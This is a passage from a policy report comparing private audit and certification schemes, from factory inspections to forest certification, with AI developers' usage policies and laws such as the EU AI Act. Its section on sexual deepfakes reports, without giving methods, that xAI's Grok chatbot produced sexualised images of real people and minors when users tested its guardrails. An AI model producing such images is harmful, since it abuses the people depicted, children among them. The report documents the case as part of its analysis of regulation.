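Nike, which had 90 compliance staff in 21 countries, checked far more than the chemical association did. It gave Locke and colleagues its internal data, which showed that 575 factories averaged 65 out of 100 on their first in-depth audit. Scores ranged from about 20 to about 90, with an average of 77 in the Americas and 58 in South Asia. Factories scored better in countries where the rule of law was stronger, which suggests that Nike's private inspections did not make up for weak public enforcement.

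Nike's measures gave conflicting results on whether factory conditions had improved. Among the 117 factories that had a second in-depth audit, the average score rose from 64 to 70. But Nike's local compliance managers also graded each factory from A to D, based on all audits and visits. Of the 763 factories with at least two grades, 22% finished with a higher grade than they started with, 36% with a lower one and 42% with the same one.

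Interviews with Nike's staff suggested one explanation, that factories may have learned to prepare better paperwork and coach their workers for the in-depth audit, which relied heavily on documents. The local managers, who knew the factories, were harder to fool. The graders may also have become stricter, since Nike had raised its demands over the years, in which case the lower grades would exaggerate the decline. Without a comparison group of unaudited factories, nobody can say how conditions would have changed if Nike had not monitored them.

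Factories that Nike's staff visited more often scored higher, even when Locke and colleagues left out visits by compliance staff. They thought the production specialists might be helping indirectly. A factory that plans its work better needs less overtime, and one that has invested in training its workers has a reason not to drive them away.

*Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) tests this idea more directly. Nike had promoted lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and defects, among its clothing suppliers in 11 developing countries. Researchers compared changes at factories that adopted it with changes at those that didn't, following more than 300 in total. Adoption was associated with a fall of 15 percentage points in violations that mostly concerned wages and hours, but it had no effect on health and safety. Better planning may remove a factory's need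 for overtime, but it doesn't give the owner a reason to pay for safety improvements such as fire escapes.

### What certified forests gained

The best recent evidence in favour of a private scheme comes from central Africa. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) covers logging concessions, areas that a company has the right to log, in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The researchers paired seven certified concessions with seven uncertified ones nearby, choosing sites within each pair that were similar in elevation and in distance from roads, rivers, settlements and protected areas. Cameras at 474 locations took nearly 1.3 million photographs of 55 mammal species.

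Mammals passed the cameras 1.5 times as often in certified concessions as in uncertified ones. The difference was greatest for animals heavier than 10 kilograms, which appeared between 2.5 and 3.5 times as often, depending on their size. Forest elephants appeared 2.5 times as often. There was no difference for rodents and other small species.

This pattern fits what certified companies have to do. Logging roads open remote forest to hunters, who prefer large animals, which reproduce slowly. Certified companies close old roads, ban the transport of wild meat, provide workers with other meat and send out rangers. Zwerts and colleagues also found fewer signs of hunting in the certified concessions, though they could not separate the effects of the different measures.

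Fourteen concessions is a small sample, and the companies were not a random selection. A company that already managed its forest well would have found certification easier to get, so part of the difference may have existed before certification. One certified company also refused the researchers access.

Rana and Sills (2024), in *Inviting oversight*, addressed the selection problem more directly in two states of the Brazilian Amazon. Using satellite data from 2001 to 2019, they matched small plots of certified forest with similar uncertified plots that also had legal status for sustainable logging. Certified and uncertified forests differed systematically from the start. After allowing for these differences, they found that certification reduced the probability of deforestation, although not consistently in every region.

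Broader studies are less encouraging. Dröge, Depoorter and colleagues (*Does forest management certification halt forest loss at country level?*, 2025) analysed more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019 and found no significant link between certified area and forest loss. They acknowledge that national totals may hide local benefits. Matias, Cagnacci and Rosalino (*FSC forest certification effects on biodiversity*, 2024) pooled earlier studies from around the world and found a neutral overall effect on species abundance. Doswald, Murat and Prowse (*Effectiveness of certification and land tenure interventions to conserve forests*, 2025) found too few rigorous studies of certification in developing countries to combine statistically.

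These results are compatible because certification can keep hunters out of one concession without affecting a farmer who clears forest elsewhere and doesn't need a certificate. The good results from Gabon and Congo concern large mammals on well-run logging land, so they give little reason to expect certification to stop deforestation.

### Who pays the auditor

Most evaluations have to trust auditors' reports to some extent. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how often auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat misreported, and then tested a remedy.

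Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors. An auditor had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, or nearly $500 at the time, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

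The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, and the researchers randomly assigned half of them to a new system. They chose an auditor at random for each of these plants and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

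Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would pass without attracting attention. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

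The plants also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate reports put these plants at the greatest risk because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, and these could include having a plant's electricity cut off.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. They argued that each change depended on the others to work. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no rechecks can still take a bribe. Rechecks are less effective if the plant still chooses its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still attracts business.

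Short and colleagues looked for similar influences in audits of private supplier codes. They compared audits of the same factory under different conditions, using records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer. They reported 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, perhaps because that person was friendly with the managers or tended to look in the same places. All-female teams reported about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. Better-trained teams also found more. Unannounced audits turned up slightly more than announced ones, but that difference could have been due to chance.

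These effects seem small beside the results from Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. Short and colleagues had no independent record of factory conditions, so they could detect differences between auditors but not violations that every auditor missed. The buyer also nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that had to pay for an audit had less opportunity to shop for a lenient auditor than a plant in Gujarat.

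### Karachi and Savar

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi that made jeans for the German discount chain KiK. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of the workers. Short and colleagues recount that weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a standard for working conditions from a respected non-profit. The locked exits and barred windows clearly violated that standard. RINA, an Italian certification company, had issued the certificate after a local contractor inspected the factory.

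A Pakistani court later convicted two men of setting the fire after an extortion attempt failed. Auditors can check whether doors open, even though they can't be expected to prevent arson.

The auditors in Karachi missed a hazard that was on their checklist, but the most important hazard at Rana Plaza in Savar, outside Dhaka in Bangladesh, was not on the checklist. The eight-storey building housed five clothing factories, and its owner had added floors illegally. On 23 April 2013, large cracks appeared in the structure. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff away the next day, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside. The building collapsed that morning and killed more than 1,100 people.

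Auditors had inspected at least two of the factories under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme of mainly European retailers. The scheme's audits covered subjects like working hours, child labour and fire safety, but not whether the building could carry the weight of its upper floors, so an honest and competent auditor could have completed the checklist without finding the danger. Public building inspectors were responsible for checking the structure, and they had not stopped the owner either.

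### How the Bangladesh Accord differed

Three weeks after the collapse, a group of retailers and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies eventually joined. Short and colleagues say the retailers agreed because of intense pressure on their reputations, and put the money for repairs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

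Unlike a supplier code, which binds the factory, the Accord bound the buyers. The unions could enforce it through binding arbitration, in which a private tribunal makes a decision that courts will uphold. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands for failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired in time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of which went to repairs.

The Accord employed its own engineers under an independent chief inspector, and the brands paid for them through annual fees. It published a report and a corrective plan for each factory, identified by name. By contrast, Locke and colleagues describe independent reports on Nike's suppliers that were public but did not name the factories.

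If a factory refused to make repairs, every signatory brand had to stop buying from it. This mattered because a factory that loses one customer over a blocked exit can often find another. The brands also had to make sure the factory could afford the repairs, for example by lending it money or paying higher prices. Codes of conduct had usually left that cost to the supplier.

In the first round, the engineers inspected about 1,100 factories and found hazards in every one, more than 80,000 in total. Many of these factories had for years supplied brands that had codes of conduct. Many repairs were years late, but by 2020, when the Accord handed over its work in Bangladesh, it covered about 1,600 factories and reported that they had fixed over 90% of the hazards from the initial inspections.

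It is hard to say how many of these repairs the Accord caused, because its factories were not a random sample and North American brands ran a parallel programme. Factories outside both programmes, under government supervision, made much slower progress, but they also tended to be smaller and poorer. The Accord's figures came from its own staff, although anyone could look up a named factory and dispute its report.

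The Accord also had a narrow scope. It did not regulate wages or working hours, and at first its engineers did not inspect boilers. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory under the Accord in Gazipur, north of Dhaka, and killed more than ten people. The Accord then extended its inspections to boilers.

Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government had long objected to a foreign body with so much power. In 2020 a new council took over the inspections, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions. The brands and unions later signed a similar agreement for Pakistan, more than ten years after the fire in Karachi.

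### Conditions for an audit that works

The table compares an ordinary factory audit with the Gujarat experiment and the Accord.

| | Ordinary factory audit | Gujarat experiment | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The buyer, or a factory that wants a certificate | Researchers, at random | The Accord |
| Who pays | The buyer or the factory | A central pool | All signatory brands, through fees |
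| Who checks the work | Often nobody | Independent engineers repeat 20% of readings | The Accord's own engineers return to check repairs |
| Who sees the results | The buyer and the factory | The plant and the state regulator | The public |
| What a failing site risks | One buyer may leave | Fines, closure or loss of electricity | All signatory brands must leave |

Audits work better when the audited company doesn't pay the auditor, but this may not be essential. Logging companies normally hire and pay their own Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) auditors, yet Zwerts and colleagues found more large mammals in certified concessions than in uncertified ones. A separate body supervises FSC auditors and the public can read summaries of their reports, which may partly compensate for the conflict of interest.

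Without rechecks, a buyer cannot tell whether a factory passed its audit because it was good or because the auditor was lenient. Rechecks can be infrequent. In Gujarat, repeating one reading in five was enough as part of the package, probably because auditors could not predict which one the engineers would repeat. At Ali Enterprises, a second inspector would have needed only a few minutes to find a locked exit.

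Published findings allow outsiders to test a scheme's claims. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because federal law required chemical plants to disclose their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. A free press may have a similar effect. Short and colleagues found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories in countries with greater press freedom.

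Sanctions have to hurt the violator, and someone must be willing to impose them. The chemical association could expel a member but never did. A clothing brand may be tempted to keep a cheap and reliable supplier despite its violations. The Accord reduced this temptation by requiring all signatories to drop such a supplier together and by letting the unions take a reluctant brand to arbitration.

The strongest results also depended on a state that was able to act. Plants in Gujarat feared the regulator, and nuclear operators in the United States knew that a federal agency could close them. Although the Bangladeshi government was a weak enforcer, the Accord relied on courts in the buyers' countries as well as on private inspectors. Its signatories were mostly large companies in Europe and North America, where courts could make them obey an arbitration award.

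### Compared with what?

Defenders of private schemes object that critics compare the schemes with an ideal inspector. In many exporting countries, the real alternative is a government inspector who rarely comes, lacks equipment or takes bribes, so a flawed private audit could still be better than no inspection. Gujarat's pollution regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the state's high court introduced private audits because public inspections seemed to be failing.

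The forest studies come closest to testing this defence, because certified and uncertified concessions in the same country have the same government. If the two groups were similar to begin with, the difference between them is a fair estimate of what certification adds. Certification seems to have added a good deal in Gabon and Congo. Zwerts and colleagues found that large mammals were about as common in certified concessions there as in published counts from the region's protected areas, some of which lack the money to control poaching. Rana and Sills concluded that certification is most useful where government is weak and the pressure to clear forest is high.

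Responsible Care operated alongside much stronger public regulation. American chemical plants already had to disclose their emissions and comply with federal law, and King and Lenox detected no improvement from adding a private code without inspectors.

The defence is weaker when an audit gives false assurance. A buyer that knows nobody has inspected a factory may send someone to look, but a certificate like the one at Ali Enterprises gives it a reason not to. Critics also argue that private monitoring displaces public inspectors and unions, in which case the private scheme would be partly causing the state's weakness.

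Weak private audits can also be improved, rather than replaced with weak public inspection. Auditors in Gujarat received about 21,000 rupees (a little over $400) more per audit under the new system than under the old one. Even with the cost of the rechecks, this was a modest price for reports that the regulator could use.

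## Do usage policies anticipate the law, or copy it?

AI developers' usage policies seem partly to anticipate the law and partly to copy it. Foreign brands' codes of conduct for suppliers, by contrast, often repeated public law that the local government did not enforce. Locked factory exits, for example, were already illegal in Pakistan when brands wrote codes against them. AI developers had rules for chatbots and image generators before most legislatures had debated either. But American states had legislated on undisclosed bots and fake election videos by 2019, before Anthropic existed, and several clauses in Anthropic's policy closely follow the wording of the European Union's AI Act.

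### A test for anticipation

Private rules that predate a similar law are easy to find, but coming first does not show that they contributed to it. Under a stricter test, besides coming first, the private rule must cover the same conduct as the law and place duties on the same people. There must also be a record, such as a committee report or a sponsor's speech, showing that lawmakers drew on the rule.

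A rule's appearance in a usage policy before it appears in law is weak evidence that the developer anticipated the law. A company can change its policy in an afternoon, while a statute may take years and its drafts are public for much of that time, so a developer can copy a bill and have its rule in force before the bill passes. Long policies also cover so much that, for almost any new statute, some related clause will already exist. And when a scandal prompts both a company and a legislature to act, the company may be quicker.

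Whether a policy came before the law can also depend on which date is used for the law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and the act is dated 13 June 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). One version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 6 June 2024, a week before the act's official date but months after its final wording became public.

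The record of influence is the hardest condition to check, because lawmakers do not always disclose where they found an idea and companies lobby in private. If no record turns up, influence is unproven but still possible.

### Sexual images made without consent

The best candidate for a rule that anticipated the law seems to be the ban on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people. Anthropic's September 2023 policy already prohibited all pornographic content, which would include such images. The January 2025 policy of SpaceXSI, then called xAI, more specifically prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone, including images made with AI, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within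 48 hours of a victim's request.

Both private rules are older than the federal act, but Virginia criminalized sharing such fakes in 2019. The rules also match the act only in part, since the developers told users not to make the images, whereas Congress punished people who publish them and required platforms to remove them. Senator Ted Cruz, a sponsor of the act, argued for it by citing the case of a Texas schoolgirl whose classmate had circulated fake nude pictures of her. Cases like hers explain the act well enough without any influence from developers' policies.

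In late 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. According to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026), Grok published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently violating xAI's own ban on sexualising children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, as well as internal documents reportedly showing that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

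Governments reacted within days, mostly under laws they already had. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) lists responses from ten countries and the European Commission by mid-January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia restricted it the next day. India relied on an information technology act from 2000, and Malaysia on a communications act from 1998. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing. Britain had a more recent law, a 2025 act that made it an offence to create such images or ask for them, according to *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

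Four American senators did mention private rules, but none proposed them as a model for a statute. Hendrix and Jahangir quote Cruz, who called the images a clear violation of his act and noted that they also broke X's terms. The three others asked Apple and Google to enforce terms of service that appeared to ban what Grok was doing. The senators wanted private terms as a second means of enforcement, which was useful because the platforms' duty to remove images under Cruz's act would not start until May 2026.

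The European Union did write a new rule banning "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added one in March 2026, and Parliament put forward its own version, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) attributes the ban to outrage over Grok.

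Officials disagreed about whether Europe needed the ban. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendments through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived gap in the law. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, thought existing law, starting with the Digital Services Act, was already enough to secure a degree of compliance. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe should enforce its old rules before adding new ones. In early December 2026, the Commission had still not decided its case about Grok under the Digital Services Act. In October, Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, was still publishing updates on an investigation it had opened in January.

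The EU AI Act's ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The opening of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the spread of nudification apps and the harm to women and children as reasons for the ban. It credits no developer's policy as a source, though it mentions "usage restrictions" once in a list of possible safeguards that also includes cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output. Unlike a usage policy, the ban also prohibits developers from marketing a system that foreseeably produces such images unless it has adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably. A company could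 therefore forbid its users to make the images and still break the law, which is roughly the position xAI would have been in had the ban applied in January.

SpaceXSI's policy of August 2026 expressly forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons". The January 2025 version did not use those words. The company could have added them at any time between the two versions, so they may be a response to the scandal, to litigation or to the new regulation. If the older private rule influenced the European ban at all, it was because the rule had failed.

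### Chatbots that must identify themselves

From September 2023, Anthropic required businesses to tell customers who dealt directly with a Claude chatbot that it was an AI system. A comparable duty under the AI Act took effect almost three years later, on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The European Commission proposed a duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI in April 2021, and California's law on bots had been in force since July 2019. That law forbids people to use a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anthropic's disclosure rule therefore didn't anticipate the idea, although it covers more conversations than California's law. An AI agent that only answers tenants' questions about parking, without disclosing that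 it is an AI, would break Anthropic's rule but probably not California's law, because it isn't selling anything.

### Fake candidates and officials

In 2019, Texas and California passed laws on fake videos of election candidates. Texas made it a crime to create and publish such a video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result.

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no clause on imitating candidates, though it banned disinformation campaigns and prohibited businesses from running targeted political campaigns. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Less than three weeks later, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on automated calls covered AI voices.

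Anthropic's June 2024 policy prohibited impersonating "real entities" in general. Its current policy names candidates, officials, election authorities, campaigns and news outlets, and also forbids mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. The detailed clauses therefore came after both the state laws and the New Hampshire calls. Anthropic may also have added them because it relaxed its general ban on campaigning and so had to distinguish deceptive campaigning from the honest kind it now permits.

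### Anthropic's policy beside Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the European Union forbids outright. The table compares five of them with Anthropic's current rules. The middle column shows which of three versions of Anthropic's policy (September 2023, June 2024 and November 2026) was the first to contain a similar rule.

| Practice | Anthropic's current rule | Earliest version | Article 5 |
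|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Bans rating people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notification or consent | September 2023 | Bans scoring people on behaviour or personality if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Manipulation | Bans products that distort behaviour by subliminal, manipulative or deceptive means | June 2024 | Bans similar techniques if significant harm results or is likely |
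| Exploiting vulnerable people | Bans deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people | June 2024 | Bans exploiting age, disability or social or economic situation, if significant harm results or is likely |
| Emotion recognition | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | June 2024 | Banned in workplaces and schools, with the same exception |
| Biometric categorisation | Bans inferring traits such as race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data | June 2024 | Bans similar inferences, with some exceptions, including for law enforcement |

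Shared wording is better evidence of copying than shared subjects. Anthropic's biometric clause lists race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation, and the AI Act lists the same items in the same order. The European Union's older data protection law has a similar list but puts trade union membership after beliefs. Anthropic's June 2024 policy also prohibited practices that exploit people's "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", a phrase also found in Article 5 of the AI Act. The two matches are very unlikely to be coincidental.

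Anthropic's social scoring clause appears to come from an earlier draft of the EU AI Act. The 2023 version of the clause referred to people's "trustworthiness or social behavior". The Commission's 2021 proposal also mentioned trustworthiness, but the final Article 5 does not. Copying is less certain for this clause, because critics of social scoring often used the same word.

Later edits brought the policy closer to the act. In June 2024 Anthropic banned systems that infer "people's emotions", without exceptions. The current version refers to the "emotions of a natural person", a typical phrase in European legislation, and includes the act's exception for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic made that change between June 2024 and November 2026.

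Anthropic does not name the AI Act as its source. In August 2025 it gave "regulatory developments" as one reason for revising the policy, along with user feedback, product changes and its enforcement priorities, but did not specify which developments. Article 5 had applied since 2 February 2025, and the act's duties for developers of general-purpose models had started less than two weeks before the announcement.

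### The high-risk lists

Annex III of the act lists uses that are permitted but high-risk and subject to duties such as human oversight. The list overlaps with seven of Anthropic's eleven high-risk areas: credit, insurance, employment, education, access to healthcare, public benefits, and decisions on legal status or disputes. Even in these areas the match is loose. For example, the annex covers only life and health insurance, while Anthropic's list covers insurance in general. Anthropic also includes private renting and personal advice on law, medicine and investments, which the annex does not list. The annex includes some police uses of AI, while Anthropic bans any use of its models for law enforcement decisions.

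The case for copying is weaker here than for Article 5, because a careful drafter in 2024 could have produced a similar list from American sources. American anti-discrimination law has specifically covered credit, jobs and housing for decades. Colorado's first AI act, which predates Anthropic's June 2024 policy, also covered insurance and legal services.

Anthropic's policy did, however, move closer to the European model of permission with conditions. In September 2023 Anthropic prohibited businesses from making automated decisions about people's eligibility for jobs, housing or credit. In June 2024 it classified such uses as "high-risk" and allowed them under its review and disclosure conditions. The new rule is looser than the old one, so following a statute does not always make a private policy stricter.

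Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to Cooley, legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were not ready.

### Chinese rules in Chinese policies

Chinese developers must copy public rules. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek both prohibited users from generating content "subverting state power", "overthrowing the socialist system" or damaging the honour and interests of the state. Their policies, as of April 2024, were among the most similar in his sample. A third Chinese developer, 01.ai, had only 11 prohibitions, but one concerned harm to national security.

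Klyman traces these clauses to China's Basic Safety Requirements for generative AI, guidance from February 2024 that lists 31 risks developers must prohibit. China's State Council used nearly the same phrases for some of the language in its 2000 rules for websites. Baidu, which runs a search engine, may therefore have carried some of it over from its earlier terms, but the state still wrote the rule first.

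Measures the Chinese government adopted in July 2023 also require developers to act against illegal use, for example by warning users, limiting functions or suspending the service. Klyman contrasts this with the AI Act as it stood in 2024, which did not require developers to enforce their usage policies or to include any particular ban in them. Anthropic was free to leave out the Article 5 clauses, while Baidu had to include a ban on uses that harm national security.

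### What a private copy adds

A developer that copies a public rule into its policy can extend that rule to countries that have no such law. Suppose the Denver landlord meets applicants by video and wants Claude to judge from their faces whether they are nervous. Article 5 does not apply to a rental in Colorado. Even in France, its ban on emotion recognition would not cover the landlord, because the ban applies only to workplaces and schools. Anthropic's clause prohibits the use in both places. A single worldwide policy is simpler to run than one for each country, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford has described how this gives European rules influence far outside Europe. Chinese rules can spread abroad in the same way. Someone in France who accepted DeepSeek's terms in April 2024 promised not to damage the honour of the Chinese state.

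A usage policy that copies a law can also take effect before the law does. Anthropic's clauses on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation were in force almost eight months before Article 5 of the EU AI Act began to apply. Its review requirement for hiring decisions will have been in force for three and a half years when the Act's Annex III duties begin. The EU's postponement of those duties did not affect Anthropic's requirement.

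A company's policy can copy a law and still differ from it in scope. Anthropic's ban on manipulative techniques is broader than Article 5 of the EU AI Act because it doesn't require proof of significant harm. Its ban on social scoring is narrower because it now makes an exception for people who have received notice or given consent, and the act doesn't. A landlord in France who openly scored applicants might satisfy Anthropic's scoring clause but violate Article 5. Violating Article 5 would also break Anthropic's general rule against illegal use. In Denver, that general rule would prohibit the scoring only if an American law did, so the exception matters most where the law doesn't prohibit such scoring.

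Some private rules restrict more speech than an American legislature may. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a new California law against deceptive election content, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment. The amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so Anthropic can forbid undisclosed fake endorsements at any time of year.

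## When do private rules delay or replace legislation?

The First Amendment stops American legislatures from passing some of the election rules that Anthropic can impose. In most other areas legislatures can act, but a company's rule may make them less inclined to do so. Economists have modelled this possibility since the 1990s, usually using pollution as the example, and political scientists have tested it on voters and officials.

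### How much self-restraint stops a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) adapts an idea from the economics of monopoly, that an established company can sometimes keep a newcomer out of its market by making entry unprofitable. In the paper's model, the newcomer is the public, which "enters" politics when people organise and press for a law. Because this is expensive, firms can deter it by giving people part of what they want in advance.

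Suppose a law against some pollutant would be worth 10 to the public, and getting it passed would cost the public 6. People will campaign for it and come out 4 ahead. If the firms instead clean up voluntarily before the campaign starts, and this is worth 4 to the public, the law would add only 6. That no longer exceeds the cost of passing it, so nobody campaigns. The public nets 4 either way, but the firms do better. If the law would have cost them 9 and the voluntary clean-up costs them 3, they save 6, plus whatever they would have spent on lobbying. Maxwell and colleagues worked out the conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off in this way.

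The firms' minimum offer follows from the same numbers:

*smallest voluntary effort that stops the law = value of the law − cost of passing it*

The harder it is for people to organise, the less firms have to do voluntarily to satisfy them. If passing the law cost 9 instead of 6, a voluntary effort worth 1 would be enough. If it cost only 2, the firms would have to supply 8. Data on American toxic chemical releases fit this prediction. Maxwell and colleagues used growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that this growth led firms to cut their releases.

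All this assumes that the public can see what the firms do. If the firms promise 4 but deliver only 2, and nobody notices, people still believe a law would add only 6, so they don't campaign and end up with 2.

| Case | Firms deliver | What people think a law would add | Does it pass? | Public's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary effort | 0 | 10 | Yes | 4 |
| Promise of 4, kept | 4 | 6 | No | 4 |
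| Promise of 4, half kept, nobody notices | 2 | 6 | No | 2 |
| Promise of 4, half kept, people find out | 2 | 8 | Yes | 4 |

In the third case, the public loses only because of the monitoring gap. Usage policies are vulnerable to the same problem, because a legislator who reads that Anthropic requires human review of tenant rankings cannot find out how many landlords comply.

Firms have other reasons to restrain themselves. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes one explanation for voluntary clean-ups, which is that pollution is a symptom of wasteful production, so reducing it also saves money. A company would do that even if no law were expected. Similarly, an AI developer has good commercial reasons to ban fraudsters whatever Congress does, so a private rule that existed before a law, or without one, is not in itself evidence of a strategy to prevent legislation.

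### Gridlock and delay

Legislation depends on agreement among legislators as well as public demand. In *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics*, Baron (2014) modelled firms that take advantage of disagreement in a legislature. His "gridlock interval" is the range of existing practices that the legislature cannot change because a move in either direction would lose a vote it needs.

If strictness is measured from 0 to 100, firms might operate at 10 while the senator with the deciding vote prefers 30. A committee chair who wants much stricter rules can propose 49, and the senator will accept because 49 is slightly closer to her preference than 10 is. But if the firms first move to 30 voluntarily, she already has what she wants and will reject anything stricter, so the firms tighten their rules by 20 points instead of 39.

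In Baron's model, firms treat self-regulation and lobbying as substitutes. When activists make an issue more prominent among the constituents of key legislators, lobbying becomes more expensive, so firms lobby less and self-regulate more. Activists can also threaten a campaign against the firm itself, which may lead it to self-regulate more than is necessary to keep the legislature gridlocked.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) describes a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. A regulator may hold back, hoping the firm will act first and save the government the cost of administering a rule, while the firm may wait in the hope that nobody will make it act. The harm continues while they wait. The possibility of self-regulation therefore saves administrative costs but causes delay. In the pollution example, if each year of waiting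 reduced the public's gain by 1, four years would eliminate it.

Egorov and Harstad found that activists gain from boycotts and other private pressure when no regulator is active, because a concession from the firm is better than nothing. When a regulator is active, however, firms restrain themselves to prevent public regulation, and activists would be better off if private pressure were not an option. By this reasoning, a campaign that persuades a developer to tighten its usage policy could set activists back in a state about to vote on an AI bill, even though the same campaign could help them in a state without one.

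### A test on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether people respond to voluntary programmes in this way. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, the groups that could demand regulation. The Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists. Their survey of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, a survey panel of people in American local government.

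The scenarios covered six environmental issues. The researchers varied how many firms in an industry joined a voluntary programme (its breadth) and how much each firm did (its depth). They then compared support for strict government regulation among people who had read different versions.

Relatively modest programmes made people in all three groups less likely to seek stricter government regulation. Firms may therefore be able to weaken demand for a law without doing everything it would require, much as the pre-emption model predicts.

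The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. People may feel that a law is mainly for firms that won't behave without one.

The experiments used hypothetical scenarios, which probably make pre-emption look easier than it is. A respondent who reads that every firm has joined has no particular reason to doubt it, but in practice legislators hear from campaigners who do. An official may also lose a donor or an election over a vote, but not over a survey answer. The experiments cannot show how long the effect lasts or whether it is large enough to change the outcome of a real vote.

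How well the findings apply to AI is also uncertain. The respondents had just read a description of the private programme, but few voters have seen a usage policy. A rule that people have never heard of cannot satisfy their demand for a law, though it might still influence a legislator who hears about it from a lobbyist.

### Video games, films and cigarettes

The video game industry is the standard example of private rules replacing legislation. In December 1993 two American senators, Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl, opened hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*. They then introduced a bill to create a federal commission on game ratings, but made clear that they preferred the industry to act first. The companies set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994, and the bill never passed. The board still rates American games more than thirty years later.

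Almost all publishers took part in the board's rating system because a few companies controlled access to the market. Console makers would not license an unrated game and the big retail chains would not stock one, so small publishers had little choice.

At first, however, shops barely enforced the ratings. The Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied teenagers to buy games rated for people 17 and over. In 2000, 85% of them succeeded, but in 2013 only 13% did. A public agency was doing some of the monitoring for a private scheme and publishing the results.

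The ratings only partly explain the absence of a law. California banned the sale of violent video games to minors in 2005, and the Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2011 under the First Amendment. It would probably have struck down a federal ban too. But the majority also cited the private rating system as a reason the state had little need for its law, so the ratings helped defeat the ban in court.

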